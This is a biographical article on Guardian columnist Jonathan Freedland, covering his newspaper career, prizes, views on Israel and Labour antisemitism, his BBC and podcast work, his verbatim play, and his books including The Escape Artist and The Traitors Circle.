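# Jonathan Freedland: Guardian columnist, broadcaster and novelist

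## Education and newspaper career

Jonathan Freedland (born 25 February 1967) is a British journalist, broadcaster and author. He is best known for the column he has written since 1997 for the Guardian, a left-liberal London daily. Most of his columns are about British and American politics, Israel and Jewish life, and some are about artificial intelligence. He also presents *The Long View*, a BBC Radio 4 series that compares a current event with one from the past. His publisher's online biography, John Murray Press' *Jonathan Freedland*, also lists two podcasts, four non-fiction books and nine thrillers, eight of them written as Sam Bourne.

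His father, Michael Freedland, was a journalist and biographer who sometimes took his son with him on broadcasting work. His mother came from Israel. Freedland went to University College School, an independent school in Hampstead, north London, and then spent a gap year on a kibbutz with Habonim Dror, a left-wing Labour Zionist youth movement.

At Wadham College, Oxford, Freedland studied philosophy, politics and economics, a common degree among British politicians and political journalists, and edited the student newspaper, Cherwell. Speakers for Schools' *Jonathan Freedland* and a biographical note from HarperCollins, which publishes several of his novels, both include these details. Their wording is almost identical, so they probably come from a single text.

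### From the Sunday Correspondent to Washington

Freedland started out as a graduate trainee at the Sunday Correspondent, a short-lived national newspaper. Ian Katz, later deputy editor of the Guardian, was a fellow trainee (Lambert, 2014, *Who will replace Alan Rusbridger at the Guardian?*, New Statesman). In 1990 Freedland joined the BBC as a news reporter. He worked mainly for Today and The World at One, Radio 4's morning and lunchtime news programmes, and did some reporting for Newsbeat on the pop station Radio 1.

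Freedland went to the Washington Post in 1992 on the Laurence Stern fellowship, which has sent a young British journalist to the Post's newsroom each summer since 1980. The Bookseller, a British book trade magazine, credits the literary agent Felicity Bryan as a co-founder and reports that the scheme is now called the Stern-Bryan Fellowship. Under the terms that the journalists' trade magazine Press Gazette printed for the 36th round, a senior Post editor chooses the fellow, who reports for the national desk for three months and can travel for one more. The Post pays a salary, and the fellowship pays the air fare and a modest sum for travel within the United States. The terms may have been different in 1992. Freedland is thirteenth on Press Gazette's list of past fellows, just before Katz, which fits a 1992 fellowship if the first was in 1980.

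Freedland joined the Guardian in 1993 and was its Washington correspondent until 1997, while Katz was its New York correspondent. After they returned home, Freedland wrote for the paper and Katz edited sections of it, and eventually whole editions.

### The column

After his return in 1997, Freedland wrote leaders, the unsigned articles that give a newspaper's opinion, and a column under his name. An early profile, the Orwell Foundation's *Jonathan Freedland*, dates the column to that year and lists his interests as American affairs, British politics and the Middle East. Alongside it, he has written an occasional column in the Daily Mirror between 2002 and 2004, a weekly one in London's Evening Standard from 2005 to 2007, and for many years a monthly one in the Jewish Chronicle, a British Jewish weekly. His work has also appeared in American publications, including the New York Times, the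 New Republic and the New York Review of Books.

Freedland won Columnist of the Year for 2002 at the awards of What the Papers Say, a television programme that reviewed the British press. According to Speakers for Schools, the judges praised his "incisive, original, strong and very outspoken views". The ceremony took place on 20 December, judging by *Four 'Independent' writers commended* (Lister, 2002), a report in the next day's Independent that mainly covered the paper's own nominees. They included David Aaronovitch, who was nominated in the columnists' category. He and Freedland both resigned from the Jewish Chronicle in the same month of 2024.

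Freedland's views have changed most on America. His first book, *Bring Home the Revolution* (1998), came out the year after he left Washington and argued that Britain needed a constitutional overhaul and could learn much of it from the United States. Within a decade he was writing more critically about American power. "Bush's Amazing Achievement", an ironically titled essay for the New York Review of Books, says that George W. Bush had united nearly everyone who studies foreign affairs, from the left-wing critic Noam Chomsky to Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser to Republican presidents. They agreed that the 2003 invasion of Iraq was a calamity, and that Bush's presidency had left the United States with less standing in the world and less security at home. Much of the essay's force comes from the people it cites. A reader might discount Chomsky on Iraq, or the San Francisco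 protesters the essay also mentions, but would find it harder to discount James Baker, a Republican former secretary of state.

The essay, which took the failure of the Iraq war as its starting point, won the David Watt Prize in 2008. The prize commemorates a former Washington correspondent and political editor of the Financial Times. For some years it tended to go to Financial Times journalists, and Press Gazette's *FT political editor wins Watt prize* (2004) recorded a third Financial Times winner in a row. The 2004 winning article was about Tony Blair's decision to take Britain into the Iraq war and the beliefs behind that decision.

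For the 250th anniversary of American independence in July 2026, Freedland revisited the admiration for the country he had expressed in his 1998 book. *I used to revere the great experiment that is the United States* (Freedland, 2026) describes a divided country in which many Americans feared for the republic, "not least because of the would-be emperor in the White House". Freedland retells Benjamin Franklin's reply to a woman who asked in 1787 whether the delegates to the constitutional convention had produced a monarchy or a republic ("A republic, if you can keep it"). He then turns to what he calls a built-in defect. The declaration of independence proclaimed all men equal in a country founded on slavery, and its main author, Thomas Jefferson, owned slaves and dreaded divine justice for it. On this account, the unease is as old as the country and predates Donald Trump. According to the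 standfirst (the line beneath the headline), Trump has exposed the great weakness of a constitution that on paper is "a thing of beauty". Freedland also sets the news beside an old story in *The Long View*, as he has done on the radio for much of the time he has written the column.

### Executive editor for opinion

In March 2014 Alan Rusbridger, the Guardian's editor-in-chief, told all staff by email that Freedland would become executive editor for opinion, as part of a reshuffle of senior posts. InPublishing printed the email in full in *Guardian announces senior editorial changes*. Freedland would have overall responsibility for the leaders, the printed paper's Comment pages, the opinion site Comment is Free, and a new review space, online and in print, for longer articles. He would also oversee a new editorial board of leader writers, columnists, editors and specialist reporters, meant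 to focus on "the bigger picture" rather than the next hour or day. For the time being, another editor, Clare Margetson, would work directly with Rusbridger on the review pages.

Freedland took up the post in May, taking charge of the paper's opinion coverage. Lambert reported that it placed him above his fellow columnists and the existing comment editor. In that role he launched Journal, a new features section in the daily paper. The paper's readers were moving online. Print sales had roughly halved from 380,000 since 2008, while the website drew more than 100 million visitors, and Americans accounted for a third of the traffic.

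He won a special Orwell Prize, a British award for political writing, the same month. The Orwell Foundation (2014) posted his entry among the winners on 21 May. Its page, *Jonathan Freedland*, lists the six articles he submitted, all from 2013: five Guardian columns and a piece for the New York Review of Books. Two are about Margaret Thatcher, who died that April. One, from the week two men murdered the soldier Lee Rigby in Woolwich, south-east London, is about whether the public should listen to what killers say about their motives. The others are about Pope Francis, a Britain in which rules "are for the little people", and antisemitism less overt than a Hitler salute. The selection is very British for a writer known for his work on America and the Middle East, and includes nothing on Israel or Washington.

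Press Gazette reported that Robin Lustig, a former BBC presenter, explained the award by saying that Freedland had been on the shortlist seven times and that his writing had "a lucidity and elegance of style that deserves reward". The main journalism prize went to another Guardian writer, Ghaith Abdul-Ahad, for reporting from the war in Syria.

Jonathan Cook, a journalist who blogs from Nazareth, criticised the prize the day after the ceremony. He called it "another gong for intellectual services rendered" to a political orthodoxy that was usually liberal, and complained that many regulars on its shortlists had been propagandists for the invasion of Iraq (Cook, 2014). The point about Iraq does not fit Freedland, given the essay that won him the Watt Prize. Cook's wider complaint, that the prize serves people already at the top of the profession, fits him better, since Freedland had just taken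 over the opinion pages of a national newspaper. Abdul-Ahad's award is evidence against that complaint, and Cook acknowledged that the shortlists had included some good and brave people.

In December 2014 Rusbridger announced that he would step down after 20 years, and Freedland's new post made him a possible successor. IBTimes UK ran the headline *Jonathan Freedland odds on favourite to take over from Alan Rusbridger*. Lambert considered Janine Gibson, who ran the website, the early favourite and called Freedland the "wildcard", with little management experience and an obvious preference for writing. Lambert also suggested that Rusbridger might have given Freedland the opinion job to set him up as a challenger. After an indicative staff vote, the Scott Trust, which owns the Guardian, chose Katharine Viner, who had launched the paper's Australian edition and was running the American one.

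Freedland gave up the opinion post in early 2016. The Spectator, a conservative weekly, broke the story in its Steerpike gossip column under the headline *Are Blairites being purged from the Guardian?*, and presented the move as part of the Guardian's turn to the left under Viner. Jeremy Corbyn, a veteran of Labour's left wing, had become party leader the previous September. Freedland was a known sceptic of Corbyn, and some colleagues reportedly took his departure as a sign of the paper's direction. A Guardian spokesman said only that he would keep his Saturday column and write widely elsewhere in the paper.

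The evidence for a purge is thin. It consists of an anonymous source in a mischievous column and the coincidence that Nick Watt, who had just missed out on the political editor's job, was talking to the BBC's Newsnight. Freedland had no great record as a manager and had seen someone else get the editorship, so he had ordinary reasons to go back to writing. But the pressure over Corbyn was real. Readers had complained that the coverage of his leadership campaign was hostile, and according to Steerpike an internal inquiry found that the paper could have taken him more seriously at the start and had since corrected this.

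Later in 2016 Freedland won Commentariat of the Year at the Comment Awards, run by Editorial Intelligence, a company that organises events for commentators. InPublishing's *The Comment Awards* lists him as a 2016 winner. The prize is sometimes misdated to 2015, but Janan Ganesh of the Financial Times won it that year, as Fenwick (2015) reported in *Financial Times wins five prizes at Comment Awards*.

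### Israel, Labour and the Jewish Chronicle

Freedland is one of Britain's better-known liberal Zionists. He defends Israel's existence as a Jewish state but criticises much of what its governments do. In 2012 he wrote that he seldom used the word Zionism because people misunderstood it as the name of a right-wing creed. During the Gaza war of 2014 he argued that each round of military action led to the next, and that only negotiation could break the cycle. In a Guardian column of 29 April 2016, he defended Israel's right to exist and hoped that Israel would recognise the "high price" that Palestinians have paid for it.

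In that column, Freedland asked the British left to treat Jews "the same way you'd treat any other minority". Corbyn had been leader for seven months, and antisemitism among Labour members had become a national story. Freedland accused the party of being in denial about it. He wrote about antisemitic statements by Palestinians with whom Corbyn had associated, and he thought that many of the party's new members were hostile to Jews. Critics on the left replied that coverage like his demonised dissent. The two sides also disagreed about who decides what counts as prejudice, and Freedland wanted the left to listen to Jews describing hostility towards them as it listens to other minorities. His opponents feared that an accusation of antisemitism would discredit a whole political movement as well as the people guilty of it. Freedland had written about antisemitism before Corbyn became leader,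 including in the 2013 column in his Orwell entry, and he later approved of the steps that Corbyn's successor, Keir Starmer, took against it in the party.

In November 2019, five weeks before a general election, Freedland wrongly reported that a man on a Labour shortlist for a parliamentary seat had been fined for antisemitic remarks on Facebook. The man fined was a different lawyer with the same name. Freedland apologised for a "very bad error" and explained that he had "passed on too hastily" information from a "previously reliable Labour source". The Morning Star, a socialist daily, accused the Guardian in its headline of smearing a Labour councillor. By Freedland's own account he had failed to check the information, and checking the man's identity would have caught the error. The mistake also gave people who already thought claims of antisemitism in Labour were overblown a real case to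 cite during the campaign.

In September 2024 Freedland resigned as a columnist for the Jewish Chronicle after it failed to check reports it published on the war in Gaza, which were said to be fabrications. David Aaronovitch, the journalist Hadley Freeman, the comedian and writer David Baddiel and others also left. Freedland kept his Saturday column in the Guardian.

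## Radio, podcasts and a stage play

Freedland stopped reporting for the BBC when he went to Washington in 1992, but he later returned to radio as a presenter. He has since added two podcasts and a stage play. The podcasts and the play cover the same subjects as his column, while his radio series covers a much wider range.

### The Long View

In *Meeting the history programmers!*, the producers of *The Long View* explained their method to historians who might want to take part. The piece was a notice for a meeting in London on 23 May, evidently in 2012, from History & Policy, a network of historians who want their research to inform public debate.

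An episode of *The Long View* lasts 28 minutes and has three scenes. The historical story has to be interesting in its own right, ideally with a twist or an unexpected ending, and is illustrated with readings from documents of the time. Historians may already know the story well, whereas *Document*, another Radio 4 history series, needed newly discovered facts. Freedland and his guests record entirely at places connected with the story. A historian is there throughout, while other guests come and go. Recording can take most of a day and yields about two hours of material.

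The producers did not want an exact match, and found the differences interesting too. One programme compared the euro with the gold standard, under which countries fixed the value of their currencies in gold. In both systems, a country in trouble could not devalue to make its exports cheaper. But a government that left the gold standard, as Britain did in 1931, still had its own currency, while a member of the euro does not. Another programme compared the WikiLeaks revelations with the capture of Charles I's secret papers in the English Civil War. The likeness is close, since Parliament published the king's letters to discredit him, but its soldiers had seized them in battle, while WikiLeaks depended on an insider.

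Other subjects have been lighter. One programme compared fears about internet gaming with earlier fears about the novel. *The other long view*, a post by the Long Now Foundation, an American organisation that promotes long-term thinking, lists older programmes on Byron and the cult of celebrity, the stock market crash of 1720, and whether Francis Drake was a terrorist.

Freedland used the method to look ahead in five episodes called *The Long View of the Future*. The first, broadcast on 25 January 2022, was about the rise of China. According to University of Dundee's *The Long View* (2022), he examined three earlier rising powers: Macedon in the fourth century BC, the rivals in the Anglo-Dutch Wars of the 17th century, and the United States in the second half of the 19th. He wanted to know how a new power and an established one might avoid conflict.

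The three cases ended differently. Macedon conquered its neighbours. England and the Dutch Republic fought three wars in just over twenty years. The United States overtook Britain economically without a war between them. This is the most hopeful precedent but a doubtful guide to China, because Britain and the United States had a common language and broadly similar political traditions, which China and the United States do not. Three cases are also very few to base a forecast on. They are more useful as a reminder that war between a rising power and an established one is common but not inevitable.

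Freedland also made two documentaries for the BBC in 2008. *British Jews and the Dream of Zion* was a two-part series for Radio 4, and *How to be a Good President* was a television programme for BBC Four.

### Two podcasts

Freedland presents the Guardian's *Politics Weekly America*, a Friday podcast about US politics with expert guests. In the edition of 16 October 2026, he and Arwa Mahdawi discussed why the vice-president, JD Vance, was trying so hard to court voters (Moon FM, 2026).

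Freedland presented nine of the ten regular editions between mid-August and mid-October that year, and Jenna Amatulli stood in for him on 11 September. Each of his editions lasted 25 to 33 minutes and had one guest. Most guests were journalists, but they also included the historian Jill Lepore and James Henson, who runs the Texas Politics Project. The main subject was the congressional elections that November. Freedland asked Henson whether the Democrats could win a Senate seat in Texas, and a week later asked David Nir of the Downballot, an elections site, why they were hopeful in other Republican states. One edition was about Donald Trump's support for the AI industry. No guest appeared on behalf of the Trump administration, so listeners heard little debate with the president's supporters.

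Freedland and Yonit Levi, a news anchor on Israel's Channel 12, began co-presenting the podcast *Unholy: Two Jews on the News* in 2021. Each week they discuss events in Israel, Jewish life and the wider world, often with guests. An earlier listing from Keshet, the Israeli media company that broadcasts Channel 12, mentions a regular feature in which they nominate people for chutzpah (brazen nerve) and for being a mensch (a thoroughly decent person). Unholy Media now publishes the podcast and sells subscribers two extra episodes a month.

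Levi and Freedland see the news from different countries. In the episode of 24 December 2021, "A Very Jewish Christmas", they discussed what Christmas is like for Jews around the world. Freedland's country was preparing for the holiday, while Levi's was having an ordinary working week. They also returned to Trump's remarks about Jews, which they had aired the week before.

Levi and Freedland differ more in circumstances than in opinion. Josh Kaplan, who gave the podcast three stars out of five in The Jewish Chronicle, wrote that the two agree about most things and called it "basically, The Rest Is Politics but for Jews". The Rest Is Politics is a popular British podcast presented by a former Labour spokesman and a former Conservative minister, a contrast of parties that Levi and Freedland don't have. The headline of Kaplan's review, *Yonit Levi and Jonathan Freedland are knowledgable about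 Israel*, goes on to describe them as respectful when they disagree.

### Jews. In Their Own Words.

Freedland's first play, *Jews. In Their Own Words.*, ran from 20 September to 22 October 2022 at the Royal Court, a London theatre known for new writing and left-wing politics. In this work of verbatim theatre, actors speak the edited words of twelve British Jews about their experience of antisemitism, much of it on the left.

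The Royal Court Theatre staged the play after a scandal. In November 2021 it was about to open Al Smith's *Rare Earth Mettle*, whose central character was a power-hungry Silicon Valley billionaire called Hershel Fink. Smith had not meant him to be Jewish, but the name sounds unmistakably Jewish and brought to mind an old stereotype about Jews and money. After complaints, Smith renamed the character Henry Finn, and the theatre apologised in *A statement in response to Rare Earth Mettle character name* (2021). Two law firms that had been important sponsors declined to renew their funding, and tickets sold badly, according to *In London, an antisemitism scandal has sparked a play about antisemitism*, a report in the American Jewish publication The Forward.

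Two people had warned the director, Hamish Pirie, about the name. An accent coach raised it in 2020, and Pirie told her that the character was based on Elon Musk, who is not Jewish. A Jewish director objected at a workshop in September 2021. In the Royal Court Theatre's *Rare Earth Mettle Internal Review Report* (2022), the board found that nobody had been deliberately antisemitic and that an explanation of the name had dropped out during fifteen drafts. It blamed Pirie's handling of the objections and the theatre's inadequate checks for the failure to act.

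The idea for Freedland's play predated the scandal. A Labour peer on the theatre's board had asked about a play on antisemitism in the party. The actress Tracy-Ann Oberman, a prominent campaigner against antisemitism, took the same idea to Vicky Featherstone, the artistic director, whom she had known since university. Royal Court Theatre's *Rare Earth Mettle events and actions status update* (2021) reproduces a November 2021 statement that mentions a verbatim work led by Oberman, in development all year. The theatre had an obvious interest in pointing this out, but Featherstone also admitted that the project had not been urgent before the outcry. She then "fast-tracked" it, as she put it in Jewish News' *Royal Court to stage ‘Jews. In Their Own Words’ show*.

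Oberman suggested Freedland as the writer. He told Featherstone he would have been "more forgiving" of the Fink affair five years earlier, before the long public argument over antisemitism in Corbyn's Labour Party. He worried that the theatre wanted only "a gesture to get them out of the PR hole", and he expected many Jews to mistrust him if he took the job. But his columns had urged institutions on the left to take antisemitism seriously, and the theatre was one such institution offering to do so. He also thought he could walk away if it went wrong.

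Freedland conducted the interviews between May and July 2022, according to *‘Jews. In Their Own Words.’ review* (Lukowski, 2022, Time Out). That left him less than three months between the last interview and the first performance. He cut and arranged the transcripts, putting people who had never met into conversation where their stories were similar. Victoria Hart, a social worker among the twelve, told Lampert in *‘A bit like shul on yomtov’* that she had been sent transcripts to check, which seldom happens to people interviewed for newspapers.

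About half the interviewees were public figures, including Oberman, the novelist Howard Jacobson, the journalist Stephen Bush, the Labour politician Margaret Hodge and Luciana Berger, a politician who had left Labour. The others included a decorator, a paediatrician and a Talmudic scholar. Jewish News had also named the historian Simon Schama when the theatre announced the show, but he was not among the final twelve.

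The play opens with Hershel Fink asking the voice of God how he came to exist. Dave Rich, of the Community Security Trust, a charity that protects British Jews, then narrates, linking present-day stories to older myths about Jews and money, blood and power. The historical scenes include attacks on Jews in York in 1190 and Lincoln in 1255. The Arts Desk's *Jews. In Their Own Words, Royal Court review* found the small, personal incidents the most interesting. Phillip Abrahams, the decorator, tips Uber drivers generously so they will not think Jews are mean. In a local shop during the pandemic, he met a man who believed coronavirus was a Jewish plot against Muslims.

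Reviewers generally admired the acting and the testimony but had more doubts about the staging. In the WhatsOnStage review *Jews. In Their Own Words at the Royal Court*, Hood (2022) found the actors superb and was moved by Hodge's account of her grandmother, whom the Nazis murdered. But Hood called the show "a hot mess" and disliked its masks and its music-hall number, "The Jews Did It". The Arts Desk's reviewer thought the same song "wonderfully satirical". Lukowski and The Arts Desk's reviewer both complained that the cast spent long stretches sitting round a table. Lukowski blamed haste and thought another year of development would have helped, which is plausible given the dates of the interviews.

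The Royal Court Theatre's own page, *Jews. In Their Own Words* (2022), gives a more favourable picture. It quotes The Arts Desk's praise for "an intelligently crafted and committed piece of political theatre" but omits the start of that sentence, which makes the praise conditional on not minding "the lack of any real drama". The Arts Desk gave the play three stars and ended its review by wishing for "a proper play about the subject". The Observer and The Jewish Chronicle, in its review *Jews. In Their Own Words*, each gave it four stars, though Freedland was then a columnist for the Chronicle and wrote for the Observer's sister paper, the Guardian.

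Several critics wondered whom the play was for. Hood argued that Jews would learn little from it and that antisemites would stay away, but this overlooks people who are neither. Ferber (2022), who is Jewish, wrote in *Jews. In their Own Words is a sharp illustration*, for the New Statesman, that she found the material deeply familiar and that the Northern Irish friend who went with her found it illuminating. The familiar material could also prompt people to share their own experiences. Freedland told The Forward that a woman in her seventies or eighties came up to him after a preview and described a schoolfriend calling her a "dirty Jew" when she was 11. Her old friends, standing beside her, had never heard the story.

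Lukowski also thought the play was too lenient on the Royal Court. It discusses *Seven Jewish Children*, Caryl Churchill's short play about Gaza, which the theatre staged in 2009 and which some critics considered antisemitic. But it omits Jim Allen's *Perdition*, a play about Jewish collaboration with the Nazis that the theatre cancelled in 1987 before the first preview. Freedland told The Jewish Chronicle before the opening that he had not tried to "spare their blushes" and would have included *Perdition* "if it fitted". The omission is still serious, since Lukowski considered *Perdition* by far the worst antisemitism scandal in the theatre's history.

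The play drew political objections from opposite sides. In the Morning Star, which had attacked Freedland's mistaken report in 2019, Conway complained in *The weighty tribulations of the Jewish legacy deserve a finer hearing* that the speakers gave "unchallenged accounts". The form Freedland chose does leave them unchallenged, since the play has no equivalent of the historian who stays at his side in *The Long View*. The Jewish Chronicle's *Freedland's play fell into the anti-Zionist trap* (2022) objected that no character was willing to defend Israel properly. Israel comes up largely as a subject on which other people test British Jews. Oberman describes colleagues asking a Jewish actor about it and, if they dislike the answer, never loving that actor "in the same way again".

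## History books and thrillers

Freedland's first book, *Bring Home the Revolution: The Case for a British Republic* (1998), drew on his years in Washington. He toured the United States and met people of different races, religions and political beliefs to see how much they could influence how their town and country were run. He concluded that Britain should become a republic and learn from American self-government, in which power comes from citizens rather than the crown. He argued that much of the thinking behind the American republic was originally British, so Britain would be bringing its own revolution home.

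The book won a Somerset Maugham Award in 1999, a prize that young British writers spend on foreign travel. Freedland himself raised an awkward objection to its argument 28 years after publication, in his anniversary column on the flaws of the American republic. The objection weakens the book's case for the American model more than its case for a republic, because Britain could elect its head of state without copying the American presidency, as Ireland does with a president who has little power.

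*Jacob's Gift* (2005) is a memoir of three generations of Freedland's family, and its title refers to his son Jacob. Freedland uses his relatives' lives to explore what it means to belong to a people, a question that also underlies many of his columns on Israel and British Jews.

### The Escape Artist

In 1986, aged 19, Freedland went to a London cinema to see *Shoah*, Claude Lanzmann's nine-hour documentary about the Holocaust. One witness, Rudolf Vrba, had escaped from Auschwitz at 19. Freedland never forgot him, and in the Jewish Book Council's excerpt from *The Escape Artist* he describes returning to Vrba's story some thirty years later, when people had begun to talk about post-truth and fake news. He says in Jewish News' *Auschwitz escapee is a hero but also a prophet* that he had felt the same unease once before, in 2000, when he covered the trial of David Irving's failed lawsuit against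 a historian who had called him a Holocaust denier.

Freedland found Vrba's first wife, Gerta, living alone in north London at 93. They talked in her garden on half a dozen afternoons in the summer of 2020, and she gave him a red suitcase full of Vrba's letters. She died days after their last conversation. He also interviewed Vrba's widow, Robin, in New York.

Vrba was born Walter Rosenberg in Slovakia and changed his name after the escape. He arrived in Auschwitz in June 1942, aged 17, and later worked in "Kanada", the stores where prisoners sorted the belongings of new arrivals. Franklin (2022) recounts in *The Dangers of Willful Ignorance* that Vrba noticed people had packed saucepans, sardines and children's toys, evidently for a new life, yet there were no children or old people in the barracks. He realised that he was in a factory of death as well as a labour camp.

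He also unloaded trains, and saw that nobody who got off knew what the place was. Vrba concluded that the killing depended on this ignorance. The victims far outnumbered the guards, and the trains came so close together that trouble with one would delay the next. He thought people who knew the truth would at least panic, though he did not expect families with small children to stage an armed revolt. In a recording included in WNYC Studios' *The Man Who Escaped from Auschwitz to Warn the World*, Vrba compares the difference to that between slaughtering pigs and hunting deer one at a time.

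The camp's underground protected him and found him a clerk's job. He came to think it existed mainly to keep its own members alive, and decided to take the facts out himself. He memorised each transport: the number of cattle cars, roughly how many people were in each, where they came from, and the numbers tattooed on those the SS kept for work. Three decades later, in a New York restaurant, he read the number on a waiter's arm and told the man which town he had been deported from and in which month.

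The escape relied on the guards' routine. Prisoners slept in an inner camp and worked in a larger outer one, which the SS normally stopped guarding at night. If someone went missing, the guards kept watch around the outer camp and searched for three days and nights, then assumed the prisoner had got away and withdrew. Anyone who stayed hidden in the outer camp for that long could walk out. In April 1944 Vrba and Alfred Wetzler, whom he knew from home, hid in a hole under a pile of timber. They sprinkled Russian tobacco soaked in petrol and dried around it, because a Soviet prisoner had told them it would repel the dogs. They came out on 10 April and walked about 75 miles to Slovakia with no map or compass.

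They worked with Jewish leaders in the town of Žilina to produce a 32-page, single-spaced report, the fullest account of Auschwitz anyone had yet written. It is a plain list of facts, with sketches of the camp. Its estimate of 1.765 million dead in two years was about four times the figure the historian Franciszek Piper later reached for the same period. Specialists have also found mistakes in its account of the crematoria, of the kind they would expect from witnesses with no architectural training, but they regard its description of the gassing as authentic.

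Vrba most wanted to warn the Jews of Hungary, the last large community the Nazis had not yet deported. Rudolf Kastner, a Jewish leader in Budapest, had a copy of the report by early May and did not pass on the warning. He was negotiating with Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer in charge of the deportations, and eventually got 1,684 people out on a train, some of them his relatives and friends. Freedland finds the evidence that Kastner kept silent in exchange "pretty compelling". Other accounts do not settle what Kastner's motives were, and the Israeli historian Yehuda Bauer says he did give the report to a Hungarian official, whose contacts translated it and got copies to churchmen and to the family of the country's regent, Miklós Horthy.

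The report moved slowly abroad. Franklin describes a papal envoy who showed little emotion until Vrba and another escaped prisoner told him that the Nazis were murdering Catholics too, and then he fainted. Allen Dulles, an American intelligence chief in Switzerland, told a British journalist, Walter Garrett, "We must intervene immediately." Dulles had already seen the report and sent it to Roswell McClelland of the War Refugee Board with the comment "Seems more in your line". McClelland took four months to forward it to Washington. Yank, a US Army magazine, wanted a "less Jewish account". Jewish leaders asked the Allies to bomb the railway lines to Auschwitz, but the Allies did not.

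Garrett broke the story on 24 June 1944. The publicity, unlike earlier private copies, led the Pope, Roosevelt and others to appeal to Horthy, who halted the deportations in early July. By then, on Freedland's figures, 437,000 Jews from the Hungarian provinces were dead and 200,000 remained in Budapest. He credits Vrba and Wetzler with saving those 200,000. The claim is fair for that July, although the Allies had also just bombed Budapest. But deportations resumed after Hungarian fascists seized power in October, and tens of thousands of Jews then owed their survival to foreign diplomats such as Raoul Wallenberg.

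Freedland concludes that Vrba was only half right to assume that people who had the facts would act on them. In New Lines' *Escape From Auschwitz* he says that people "have to not just have the facts, they have to believe them". Politicians in London and Washington had known more than Vrba imagined, and had their own wartime reasons for doing nothing. Many Hungarian Jews did not trust the report. In the book, Freedland describes a truck piled with corpses crossing the tracks in front of a group of new arrivals. The arrivals screamed, but calmed down after the truck drove on, having decided that "it was their eyes, not their captors, that were telling lies".

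Bauer argued that Hungary's Jews already had enough information by early 1944 to work out what awaited them, and that the problem was "inadequate absorption" of it. Freedland cites him and accepts that Vrba was naive. If Bauer was right, sending the report out sooner would probably have saved some people, but perhaps not many. George Klein, a teenager working for the Jewish Council in Budapest, saw a copy and told his family. His uncle, a doctor, nearly hit him for believing such nonsense. Older relatives and friends mostly disbelieved him too, while the younger ones wanted to act. When Klein was due to board a train, he ran, and he survived.

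Governments, by contrast, had the report for weeks and acted only after newspapers printed it, because, according to Freedland, publicity shamed them. This is hard to reconcile with his closing remark to WNYC Studios that truth "is all we have, and it stands between us and tyranny". In 1944 the truth was of little use until people believed it or officials feared embarrassment. Freedland also compared Vrba, in Jewish News, to a Jewish prophet whose warning goes unheeded, and that comparison fits the evidence better.

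Franklin called the book "riveting". The most detailed criticism came from Alan Twigg, a Canadian journalist who knew Vrba. His *Freedland on Vrba* (2022) found the book intelligent and valuable but disputed the statement that Vrba and Wetzler were the first Jews to break out of Auschwitz. Siegfried Lederer, a Czech Jew, had walked out on 5 April 1944 in an SS uniform that an SS man had given him. Freedland also tells Lederer's story, and elsewhere in the book he uses the narrower phrase "the first Jews to engineer their own escape". Twigg objected to this phrase too, because four other prisoners had built the hiding place and one of them, a Jew called Eisenbach, was free for several days before he was caught. A safer wording would be that Vrba and Wetzler were the first Jews to get out without a guard's help and stay free.

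Twigg also complained that Freedland barely credits Vrba's own memoir, written with the journalist Alan Bestic, which had told much of the story decades earlier. The memoir's current edition appears once, deep in Freedland's bibliography. The complaint is reasonable and easy to check, though Twigg has since published a rival biography and his website has become harsher about Freedland. His charge that Freedland plays down Vrba's anger at Zionist leaders is harder to accept, given Freedland's verdict on Kastner, one of those leaders.

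*The Escape Artist* reached number two on the Sunday Times bestseller list. It made the shortlist for the Baillie Gifford Prize, Britain's best-known award for non-fiction, according to the Blavatnik Family Foundation's *Presenting The Baillie Gifford Prize 2022 Shortlist* (2022). It was also a finalist for the Rathbones Folio Prize and for Waterstones Book of the Year, which the chain's booksellers nominate. *Waterstones Book of the Year 2022 Shortlist* (2022), in the American science fiction magazine Locus, lists it among the titles "of genre interest", beside two fantasy novels, although it is non-fiction. In the United States it won two National Jewish Book Awards, for biography and for books on the Holocaust, according to the Jewish Book Council's *72nd National Jewish Book Award Winners*. Penguin Random House's *There's a Book for That* (2023) dates the council's announcement to 18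 January 2023.

### The Traitors Circle

*The Traitors Circle* (2025) is about Germans who criticised Hitler in front of someone who betrayed them. On 10 September 1943 Elisabeth von Thadden, a devout Christian and former headmistress, gave a tea party in Berlin. According to Cornwall's *Tea & Treachery*, the guests included Otto Kiep, a former diplomat; Arthur Zarden, once a senior Treasury official; and Hanna Solf, an ambassador's widow whose salon had brought critics of the Nazis together since the 1930s. At the last minute von Thadden also invited a young doctor, Paul Reckzeh.

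Reckzeh was a Gestapo spy who lived until 1996. He applauded the talk of overthrowing Hitler and then reported it, and anti-Nazi officials leaked his report, according to Publishers Weekly's review of *The Traitors Circle*. Arrests, trials and executions still followed in 1944, and von Thadden and Kiep were among the dead.

Historians had already written about several of these people, but Cornwall credits Freedland with the first account to combine their stories. Most of the circle came from the aristocracy or the upper levels of German society, which gave them access to power and for a long time kept the Nazis from watching them closely. Lamey (2025), in *Book review*, for the Church Times, found it astonishing that they got away with so much, and took from the book that finding like-minded people under a tyranny is both important and dangerous. Rose (2025), in *The Traitors Circle by Jonathan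 Freedland*, points out that they were all gentiles, so the book is a change from Freedland's earlier writing about the period.

Five Books' *Books by Jonathan Freedland* quotes the Guardian's praise for *The Traitors Circle* as an "impeccably sourced history book that reads as propulsively as an airport thriller". Freedland writes for the Guardian, so the Economist's choice of it as a book of the year carries more weight. Hachette UK's page for the book advertises that choice and its place on the Sunday Times bestseller list.

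Cornwall compares the book's pace to that of *The Passenger*, a 1938 novel by the German Jewish writer Ulrich Alexander Boschwitz. Freedland knew Boschwitz's work well. He had based his children's book *King Winter's Birthday* (2024) on an unpublished story that Boschwitz thought up while the British were holding him on the Isle of Man.

### Sam Bourne

Freedland's fiction began with an idea he had carried around for decades and thought could only be a thriller. His agent and publisher wanted him to use a pen name. In a 2012 Five Books interview, *The Best Classic Thrillers*, he explains that they feared people who disagreed with his column would avoid the novels, and that his two serious non-fiction books might confuse thriller readers. The agent also thought his real name sounded like "a pointy headed columnist for a pointy headed newspaper". Freedland found the pen name liberating. The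 heroine of *The Last Testament* is a peace negotiator between Israelis and Palestinians, and he did not want to have to keep the novel consistent with his columns.

Freedland has called his journalism a "conveyor belt" of ideas for his novels. Over dinner, the former Labour cabinet minister James Purnell told him about a mutual friend's mother, who was evacuated as a child with a group from Oxford to Yale in 1940 and had always suspected a hidden reason for it. The story became *Pantheon*, which draws on the popularity of eugenics among British left-wingers and American academics before the war. Freedland was the Guardian's executive editor for opinion when *The 3rd Woman* came out under his own name. Bellotti reports in *Journalist Jonathan Freedland on his new novel* that he admitted to being in a "privileged" position for a thriller writer, since the paper had recently exposed phone hacking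 and government surveillance.

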